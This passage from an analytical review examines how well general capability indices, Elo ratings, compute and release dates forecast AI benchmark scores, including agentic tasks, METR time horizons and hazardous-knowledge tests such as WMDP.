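Epoch AI has fitted such a line to the ECI values of reasoning models such as o1. The line passes through 155.8 on 1 January 2026 and 170.0 a year later. If the expected score on a test is 50% at an ECI of 165, and each additional point adds 0.15 to its logit, the forecast score is 20% for January 2026, 42% for early July and 68% for January 2027.

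The line uses only frontier models. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as frontier if no earlier model scored higher or, when compute is the input, if no model with less compute did. Without this rule, the line would describe the average release, which includes many weak models. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a rating of 1259 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from the same month, had a rating of 1054, lower than Llama 2 70B from the year before. A safety forecaster wants to know about models like Qwen2.5-72B. The rule pushes the line slightly too high, because a model can count as frontier when its score is high by chance.

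Pimpale and colleagues fit the sigmoid to all the models, because they expect models with the same general ability to get the same target score, whether or not those models were the best of their time. For example, a small model from 2024 should score about as well as a frontier model from 2023 with the same factor score. Including both kinds of model gives the curve many more data points, some of them in the middle of the range.

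### A backtest of six routes

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. They predicted it from either release date or training compute, and did so directly, through PC-1, or through the Chatbot Arena Elo rating. The direct methods used a single sigmoid. They used only the first principal component, whereas Ruan and colleagues used three.

The data came from 38 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with scores on six benchmarks: IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They used each method to predict the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups.

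The researchers extracted PC-1 from the five benchmarks other than the target, so that no benchmark helped to predict itself. They also calculated the component weights only from models already available at that point in the backtest.

They first tested the curve without the line. For each method, they took the new models' actual PC-1, rating, compute or date and converted it into a predicted score. The errors below are root mean squared errors (RMSE), which measure the typical gap between forecast and result. An RMSE of 0.08 is about 8 percentage points.

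| Predictor | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Release date does worst here because strong and weak models come out at the same time. The second test covered the whole forecasting method, including the extrapolation, and counted errors only for frontier models.

| Route to the score | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date |
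|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release dates through PC-1 gave about a third less error than forecasting from release dates directly. One likely reason is that PC-1 averages over five benchmarks, so its trend is less noisy than the trend on any one of them. Forecasting from compute through the Elo rating gave by far the largest error, even though the relationship between compute and rating was close to linear among frontier models (R² above 0.91).

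An average error of 8 points is hard to judge on its own. On GPQA, all 38 models scored between 23% and 38%, so predicting 30.5% for every model would never have been wrong by more than 7.5 points. Some errors were probably unavoidable. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1% on the MATH problems, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scored 38%. A fault in how the leaderboard read the answers is a more plausible explanation than a collapse in mathematical ability.

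The comparison also depends on very few models. On MMLU-Pro, nine of the 38 meet the definition of a frontier model by release date, and only four of those were among the models to be predicted, so the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be chance. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. All the models had openly available weights and came out between March 2023 and September 2024. The "frontier" in the backtest therefore excludes GPT-4 and Claude, as well as every model trained to reason at length. The results are a reason to prefer a general scale to direct extrapolation when forecasting question-answering tests a few months ahead, but they provide little evidence about forecasts for agentic or hazardous tasks a year or more away.

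### Elo ratings as a substitute for PC-1

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on agentic tests, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They used the method with the second-lowest error, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its test score from that rating. Almost every publicly available frontier model had a Chatbot Arena rating, but many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1.

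An Elo rating summarizes how often people prefer a model's answers. Under the standard formula, the chance that they prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400)),

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. The 166 points between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 2 70B correspond to a 72% chance. Ratings have no maximum, so unlike PC-1 they do not saturate.

However, a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changes as new models join. Pimpale and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting their forecasts as conditional on a model having a certain rating relative to the models of early 2025. Ratings also measure something slightly different from PC-1. The two share 74% of their variance, and some of the remainder matters for agentic tasks. GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) had almost identical ratings, 1285 and 1284. With the same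 simple agent software, GPT-4o solved 21% of the SWE-bench Verified problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33%, a difference that no curve based on the rating alone could have predicted.

There is now much less reason to use Elo ratings, because the ECI covers proprietary models even when some of their benchmark scores are missing.

### The growth rate of the ECI

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the ECI scale, where 20 points correspond to 0.84 of these units, the rate is about 13 points a year (11 to 16).

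The estimated rate does not depend much on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date matters more. Their main analysis begins in 2023, and adding the sparse data from earlier years lowers the rate to 0.42. Over three years, the lower rate reduces the forecast by 0.4 units, or about nine months of progress at the main analysis's rate.

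The rate may not be constant. Ho and colleagues also fitted two lines with a change of slope between them, and the fit was best with the change in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which uses data back to December 2021, puts the change in the same month. Epoch AI's more recent analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, instead fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

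| Analysis | Period or models | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 onwards, one line | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | Before April 2024 | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | After April 2024 | 16 |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | Before April 2024 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | After April 2024 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | Non-reasoning models | 6 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | Reasoning models | 14 |

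The figures for Ho and colleagues are approximate conversions from their raw units. The analyses share most of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Models released since Ho and colleagues made their forecast in autumn 2025 provide a better check. Starting from GPT-5's ECI of 150 in August 2025, their average rate gives about 161 for June 2026. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, the record-holder from that month, at 162.5. Progress also continued at a similar pace within 2026, with the frontier gaining 7.4 points in the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5, equivalent to 15 a year.

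Progress looks less regular over shorter periods because records come in jumps. In October 2025, the best model was 2 points below the line that Epoch AI later fitted, but GPT-5.2 Pro had reached the line by December. When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for almost three months and was nearly 3 points below the line, a gap too small to be evidence of a slowdown.

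Epoch AI also calculates a 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model. It refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. For 1 January 2027, the interval runs from 166.2 to 176.4. On the invented test, where a model with an ECI of 165 scores 50%, the forecast score is therefore between 55% and 85%, ignoring any error in the sigmoid.

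The date when a dangerous capability threshold will be crossed is often more useful than the score on a given day. If the threshold were 50% on this test, the central line would cross it in late August 2026, the upper edge of the interval in late April, and the lower edge in late November. A developer planning safeguards would therefore have to allow for about seven months of uncertainty, even if the trend continued unchanged and the curve were exactly right.

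### The break in 2024

The trend changed in 2024, and forecasts from before the change were too low. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast that extended the frontier line from the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They chose this date because it was close to the worst possible moment for a forecast. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

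The forecast's error depends on which model the line starts from. In Epoch AI's September 2026 values, a line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives an ECI of 131 for August 2025, the month GPT-5 scored 150. Adding LLaMA-65B, which Meta released 18 days before GPT-4 and scores 16 points lower, makes the line steeper and raises the forecast to 140. This is still too low by about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

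Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to find out how quickly a forecaster could notice one. They generated models whose capabilities sped up at a known date, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and estimated the capabilities from those scores. They then fitted two lines to the frontier and flagged an acceleration if the second was steep enough relative to the first. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when it affected all models. Noise affected detection time more than anything else did. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

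The detector also raised many false alarms. When simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated. Even if the detector never misses a real acceleration, a 38% false-alarm rate means that an alarm should raise that belief to only 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to decide what to investigate further. The method also assumes a single sudden change, but they point out that real accelerations may be more gradual.

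On the real data, the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, so the 2024 break fell just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues had required to count a break as an acceleration. Comparing forecasts gives better evidence of an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data and used it to predict later results, mainly over the following six months. The data came from the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code without external tools. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started at a higher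 level and improved two to three times as fast.

Several curves that keep accelerating also did well on individual measures, and the data can't yet rule them out. Over six months they differ little from a pair of lines, but over several years they would give much earlier dates for reaching a dangerous capability threshold.

A single straight line worked best for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on coding under such tight limits. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

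The timing of the break doesn't quite fit the idea that reasoning models caused it, since it came in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a similar problem with METR's time horizon, where the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024 and several models without built-in chain-of-thought lie on it. Epoch AI, however, dated the acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

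The fitting method may cause part of the mismatch. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for non-reasoning models. A fit that requires the two lines to meet can't represent this jump, so it places the bend earlier. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. This could explain an early break in the ECI even if training didn't change then, but it doesn't explain why models without built-in reasoning would be on METR's faster trend.

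### What a straight line assumes

Pimpale and colleagues note that a release date has no inherent effect on performance. It works as a predictor because developers have steadily increased training compute and improved their algorithms. Ho and colleagues separate these two causes with the equation

C = k × ln(compute) + b,

where C is capability and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Within three families of Llama models, where the algorithms and data stay the same, they estimate k at 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year.

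If total capability rises by 0.55 units a year, better algorithms account for 0.30 and compute for 0.25. With k at 0.168, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to contribute that much. If compute only doubled each year, capability would rise by about 0.41 units a year, or 10 ECI points. If compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 7 points a year. These figures are rough because estimates of k differ greatly between families. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at constant compute at 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

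Extrapolating the factor in a straight line therefore assumes that compute keeps multiplying at the same rate and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, or that a speed-up in one offsets a slowdown in the other. Ho and colleagues mention two ways this could fail, neither of which can be predicted from the line. Growth in compute could slow down, or AI systems could start contributing enough to AI research to speed up progress.

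The prediction interval doesn't cover such changes, because it reflects only the scatter around the existing trend. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models has an interval of 129.0 to 139.2 for mid-December 2024. OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7, above the interval.

A change in training methods can also affect the second step of the forecast. The measures on which progress sped up in 2024 mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that skills whose results are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. If the ECI rises mainly because of programming and mathematics, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate gains on other tasks.

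The two steps can therefore go wrong in opposite directions. In 2024, the line underestimated general progress, while a curve predicting a neglected skill from general ability could have overestimated that skill. The errors might partly cancel, but a forecaster cannot rely on this.

It helps to check whether the newest models still fall on the old curve before extending it. That requires testing them on the target task, which is often expensive for dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use their capability trend to predict scores on benchmarks with few results. But they say that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be better when the benchmark depends on abilities that a single scale doesn't capture.

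## How well the factors predicted agentic scores

In an agentic task, a model takes many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, it receives a software repository and a description of a bug, and has to find the faulty files, change them and run the tests. Breaking into a network or running experiments also takes this kind of work, so agentic scores matter more than exam-question scores for many safety forecasts.

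*PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect ordinary benchmarks can predict agentic scores. Solving SWE-bench problems takes planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper single-answer tests measure all three. But agents must also recover from their mistakes, and their scores can depend on the testing environment and the software that connects the model to its tools.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed in 36% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 61%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models.

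### Predicting GPT-4's agentic scores from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues tested their observational scaling law on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agentic tasks. They took the overall score from AgentBench's leaderboard and the average success rate from AgentBoard's. Across the two benchmarks they had 27 chat models, from small open models such as Dolly to GPT-4. They extracted three components from seven ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and used them to fit a sigmoid to the scores of all but the top 10% of models on each agentic benchmark. They then predicted the scores of that top 10%.

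The predictions were accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than 10% above the others. But the held-out top 10% consisted of only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. These results show that the method can work, but two models are too few to estimate how large its errors usually are.

The test also had no baseline. Ruan and colleagues compared the factors with training compute on other tasks, but could not do so here because developers had not published the compute used for the proprietary models. They collected Chatbot Arena ratings for most of the models but did not use them for prediction. Either those ratings or HumanEval alone might have predicted GPT-4's scores just as well.

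Some of the inputs were less reliable than those for the base models. The researchers took most of the proprietary models' benchmark scores from documents by the developers, who did not all use the same testing procedure. Claude 2 had no scores on HellaSwag or Winogrande, so the prediction for it relied partly on imputed values.

On both agentic benchmarks, the fitted curve gave a large weight to HumanEval, a programming test. It also emphasized general knowledge (MMLU) on AgentBench and mathematics (GSM8K) on AgentBoard. Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability is important for agents, which is plausible because agents often act by writing commands or code. However, HumanEval also separated the strongest proprietary models from the open ones particularly well. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 7 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on MMLU (70% vs. 63%),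 but 45 points higher on HumanEval (77% vs. 32%). HumanEval would therefore have received a large weight if the proprietary models were better agents for any reason, even one unrelated to programming.

Two or three components predicted agentic scores better than the first component alone. This agrees with the results on emergent tasks, but the comparison uses so few held-out scores that it is weak evidence by itself. If programming matters especially for agents, a forecaster who uses only the general factor will underestimate the agentic scores of models that are unusually good at programming for their general level.

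### One model, two scores

A model's agentic score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, passes results back to it and ends the run. Pimpale and colleagues built a deliberately simple scaffold for SWE-bench Verified. It gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a tool for editing files, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. When the model ran out of context, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions.

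Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. The best scaffolds typically let the model use more computing time or tools. Many also include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug and writing test cases, or instructions to try again after a failure.

The model's general factor is the same in both cases, because it comes from other tests. A curve that predicts agentic scores from the factor therefore applies to only one level of elicitation. One way to include the scaffold would be to add a term to the equation:

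logit(score) = e × factor + f + elicitation

If the elicitation term is zero for the simple scaffold, which scored 33%, it is about 1.2 for the best public one, which scored 62.2%, because the logits of those scores are −0.7 and +0.5. The better scaffold therefore more than tripled the odds of solving a problem.

The better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points. This was more than twice the 12-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a similarly rated model, when both used the simple scaffold.

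The elicitation term might differ between models. A stronger model may need less help from its scaffold, or it may make better use of extra tools and time. To find out, evaluators would have to run several models with several scaffolds, which most leaderboards don't do.

### Dated forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, both based on the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings. For the low-elicitation forecast on SWE-bench Verified, they fitted the sigmoid to 17 models they had run with their simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards.

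Pimpale and colleagues made similar forecasts for RE-Bench, which tests whether agents can do machine-learning research engineering. A score of 1 matches the expert baseline, but higher scores are possible, so they capped the curve at 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable average. The data came from eight frontier models tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent little effort on elicitation, so they made no high-elicitation forecast.

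| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Later milestone | 95% interval for the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 90% in January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 90% around March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.0 around December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, the two January forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are 55% and 85%.)

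The difference between the low and high forecasts is large compared with the progress expected from better models. In the low forecast, the logit rises by about one a year between January 2026 and January 2028, and the score reaches 62% in about May 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached that score in 2024 with the best public scaffold. A forecaster who predicted the models' general ability perfectly could therefore still be wrong by more than a year about when agents would reach a given score.

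The high forecast is easier to check because it refers to the best publicly known agents, whose scores are recorded on leaderboards. Showing that the low forecast was wrong would require running new models with the same simple scaffold and the same limits, so a high leaderboard score would not be enough.

Even the high forecast has a wide interval, with agents reaching 90% anywhere from October 2025 to September 2027. If scores rise by one logit a year, agents that reach 90% in September 2027 would score about 62% in January 2026, so scores from the low 60s to over 90% would have been roughly consistent with the forecast. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so it is compatible with both very rapid progress and a long delay.

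Another difficulty is that Pimpale and colleagues assumed agents could eventually solve every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's 2026 audit found that some problems were faulty. If the highest achievable score were 90%, for example, the same sigmoid would give 78% for January 2026 instead of 87%. A forecast near the ceiling can therefore be too high because of faulty problems, even if it is right about the agents' abilities.

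The high-elicitation forecast also has a problem with its data, because the scaffolds differ between models and improved over the same period as the models did. If newer models tend to have better scaffolds, some of the improvement that the curve links to higher ratings will be due to the scaffolds. Extending the curve then requires assuming that scaffolds will keep improving along with ratings, without separate evidence for this.

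These forecasts test the general factor only indirectly, because they use Chatbot Arena ratings, which had an R² of 0.74 with PC-1. A wrong forecast could come from the trend in ratings, the link between ratings and agentic scores, or the scaffold. An accurate one could result from errors that cancel out, such as overestimating the growth in ratings and underestimating how much agentic scores rise with them. Comparing a new model's actual PC-1 with its agentic score under a fixed scaffold would be a better test.

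Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low if models learned to make better use of computing time while working on a problem. They had fitted the curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning training became common. Reasoning training can raise agentic scores by more than the rating would predict, which would change the curve as well as the models' positions on it.

### From capability scores to METR's time horizon

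Ho and colleagues compared a general capability scale directly with agentic performance. For the agentic measure they used METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. They took the models that had both a time horizon and a capability score, randomly chose about 60% of them to fit a line, and used the other 40% to test it. The line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is the model's estimated capability, on the scale from which Epoch AI derives the ECI. Applying the formula to some of their published estimates gives the following time horizons.

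| Model | Capability C | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1 (high setting) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The time horizon grows exponentially with capability, C, doubling with each additional 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points.

The capability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Ho and colleagues also tried predicting it from individual benchmarks. They excluded 20 of their 38 benchmarks because fewer than five models had both a score and a time horizon. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75 and FrontierMath had 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

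Six benchmarks, each with at most 13 models, predicted agentic scores better than the general scale did. Ho and colleagues reasonably discount these results, because high correlations are easier to get with few data points. But they had only about twice as many models for the general scale, which implies around 26, with only about ten in the test group. The general scale's value of 0.85 is therefore also rather uncertain. Its clearer advantage is that it covers more models than any single benchmark.

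SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than giving every model the average time horizon. This is surprising because the benchmark itself consists of agentic tasks. The cause could be a small group of models with similar scores, or scaffolds that differ from those METR used, which would add differences unrelated to the models. Either way, the benchmark that looks most similar to the target may not be the best predictor.

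The random split makes this test easier than a real forecast. Most test models had both older and newer models in the fitting group, so the test mainly measured interpolation. Capability and time horizon both rose over time, which by itself raises their correlation. A stricter test would fit the line to models released before some date and predict the time horizons of later ones. The capability scale also includes some agentic benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that ordinary question-answering tests are enough to predict time horizons.

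A later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), allows a rough check of this kind. Its ECI, converted into Ho and colleagues' units, predicts a time horizon of about 430 minutes. METR reports 719 minutes, 1.7 times as long. In capability units the gap is only 0.14, or about three months of progress at the average rate. The formula therefore predicted fairly well when a time horizon of that length would arrive, but it considerably underestimated how long a task this model could complete. Both scales have been re-estimated since Ho and colleagues fitted the line, which may explain some of the gap.

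An error of this size is not unusual for an R² of 0.85. If the models' time horizons typically differed from their geometric mean by a factor of five, the unexplained 15% of the variance in log time horizon would leave a typical error of nearly a factor of two in either direction.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated frontier capability to about 4.4 units by October 2028 and used the formula to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But the formula gives about 115,000 minutes for a capability of 4.4, or roughly 1,920 hours. That is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. A 17-week horizon would require a capability of about 4.5 with 168-hour weeks or 4.1 with 40-hour weeks.

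METR measures tasks in human working time, so the 48 working weeks are easier to interpret. The extrapolation implies that models would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person most of a year. The figure is very sensitive to its inputs. Adding three years of growth at 0.55 units a year to GPT-5's 2.65 gives 4.3 instead of 4.4, which alone lowers the time horizon to about 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks.

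The published interval is probably too narrow as well. Its upper end is 11.5 times its lower end, and the uncertainty in the growth rate (0.45 to 0.67 units a year) alone produces almost exactly this ratio over three years. This suggests the interval leaves out uncertainty in the formula. Yet the forecast extends the line to time horizons more than 600 times as long as the one it gives for GPT-5. If the slope were 10% lower and the line still passed through the same point at a capability of 2.1, the forecast for 4.4 units would fall from 1,920 hours to about 820.

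### Whether agentic benchmarks need a factor of their own

*APTBench* (2025) concludes that general benchmarks are a poor guide to a model's potential as an agent, whereas some other studies find that agentic and general scores rise together. It compared models' scores on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K, MATH and EvalPlus, a programming test, with their scores on four agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Most of the correlations were weak, and more than half were negative.

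Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* reports the opposite pattern. Zhu used scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Twelve benchmarks had scores for enough models to meet his requirements, and 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. The same model can appear more than once with different reasoning settings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79.

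The choice of models could explain much of this disagreement, since correlations are lower among similar models. If a researcher selected models with only a tenth of the original variation in general ability, a correlation of 0.79 would fall to about 0.27. Using tests that the strongest models have nearly saturated, such as GSM8K, would lower it further. Neither effect alone makes the correlation negative, but it can become negative by chance in a small sample, or because developers improve agentic skills while neglecting others. Forecasts that compare a few leading models are therefore less reliable than the 0.79 suggests.

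Zhu focused on four benchmarks that he calls economic, because they imitate paid professional or agentic work:

- GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which consists of tasks on a command line
- τ²-Bench, which tests the use of tools in conversations with a simulated user
- τ³-Banking, which consists of banking procedures with several steps.

He asked whether these benchmarks form a factor of their own and whether several factors predict their scores better than a single index. The two answers support different conclusions.

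Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, and the second was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. The analysis still kept only one factor after Zhu removed the trend associated with release dates. But as in Krakauer's analyses, the first factor was so strong that the test had little chance of finding a modest agentic factor.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, an agentic factor appeared. After the adjustment for release dates, its loadings were 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.84 for GDPval, 0.54 for τ³-Banking and 0.50 for τ²-Bench. The factor isn't purely agentic, since AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers, had a loading of 0.69. The loadings were also uncertain, and the factor was closely related to the others. Zhu treats it as a hypothesis to test on new data.

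To test prediction, he left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. He re-estimated the factors for each group of models used for fitting, so the models being predicted could not influence them. The results for the four economic benchmarks are below, with errors in standard deviations of the benchmark being predicted.

| Predictor | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.741 | 0.46 |
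| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.77 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.81 |

A plain average predicted most of the variation in agentic scores, and was a much better predictor than release date and size. Using three factors reduced the error a little further. On a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would fall from 9.5 to 8.7 points. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and the reduction was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

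The advantage of using several factors depended on the statistical method. It appeared with both linear methods but reversed with both decision-tree methods, which fitted the economic scores less well overall. It was also no larger for the economic benchmarks than for the other eight, where the average improvement was 0.048. The extra factors therefore contain useful information about skills in general, but the result is not specific evidence of a separate agentic ability.

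A version that used only the first extracted factor predicted agentic scores very poorly, with an R² of 0.11. The plain average did well on the same data, so the poor result is more likely due to how the factor was estimated than to a lack of general ability. The average was simpler and, in this case, safer to use for forecasting.

Some models still scored far from their predictions. On GDPval, where the factors explained 88% of the variance, the version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that scored lower than predicted. Artificial Analysis tests every model with the same software, so differences in scaffolds should contribute less to these errors than if the scores came from many sources. Forecasts of the best result a model can get with any scaffold would likely have larger errors.

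Zhu's test is also easier than predicting agentic scores from ordinary benchmarks alone. When he left out one economic benchmark, the predictors still included the other three and Terminal-Bench Hard, another set of command-line tasks, which he classified as scientific coding. Terminal-Bench Hard scores probably helped predict Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu notes that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test, but he did not run it.

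## How well the factors predicted cyber, biological and chemical scores

Evidence about hazardous capabilities comes from knowledge questions, hands-on tasks in a test environment, and outcomes in the real world. A model might know how an attack works but fail to carry it out, or succeed in a test without changing what people can do in practice. A general factor can therefore predict one kind of evidence well and another badly.

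### Hazardous knowledge rises with general ability

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its creators removed sensitive information before publishing it, so it measures knowledge close to the hazardous kind. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on WMDP and many other safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

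They standardized models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MedQA (a set of medical questions), and used each model's score on PC-1 as its capabilities score. PC-1 explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 models trained as assistants, and 78.3% among 27 base models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the assistants' capabilities scores and their results on each safety benchmark.

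| WMDP subject | Correlation with PC-1 | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they reversed the WMDP scores so that more hazardous knowledge counts as less safety. The table shows the correlations with the original WMDP accuracy.

PC-1 explains 70.8% of the variance in 12 benchmarks, so a typical benchmark among them has a loading of about √0.708, or 0.84. For these models, scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, therefore follow the general factor about as closely as scores on the ordinary benchmarks used to build it.

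Training compute predicted WMDP scores about as well as PC-1 did, although the comparison is slightly uneven because compute estimates existed for only 21 of the 26 models. PC-1's main advantage here is that forecasters can calculate it when developers keep compute secret.

The models also varied widely in ability, from a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. If their general ability had varied only a third as much, the correlation for cybersecurity would fall from 0.86 to about 0.49. The general factor is therefore useful for estimating when models will reach a given level of hazardous knowledge, but much less useful for comparing two similar models.

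Developers can also deliberately break the correlation. WMDP is intended partly for testing methods that remove hazardous knowledge from a model. If such a method worked without harming other skills, the general factor would overestimate the model's WMDP score.

### Knowledge scores and practical scores can diverge

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Nova Premier with an earlier model, Nova Pro, and shows how differently scores on two kinds of biology test can change with the same improvement in a model. Besides WMDP, it used two tests in which the model has to find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, while BioLP-bench requires written answers, which another language model grades.

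| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 0.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 0.1 |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 0.6 |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% | 1.0 |

The gains on the protocol tests are much larger than on WMDP, even in logits, so the difference is not fully explained by WMDP scores being near the maximum. A forecaster who used WMDP to track progress in biology would have missed most of the improvement in troubleshooting protocols. But the table doesn't show that troubleshooting is a separate ability, because the same gain in general ability produces a larger change in logits on a test with a steeper slope, and two models are too few to estimate the slopes.

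Experts also found a gap between accurate answers and useful ones. Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, gave Nova Premier 120 biology prompts and asked three experts to score each answer. The 78 direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold for biological threats.

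Krishna and colleagues found that Nova Premier scored clearly higher than Nova Pro on public cybersecurity knowledge questions, but its average success rate on 40 capture-the-flag challenges was no higher. In these challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

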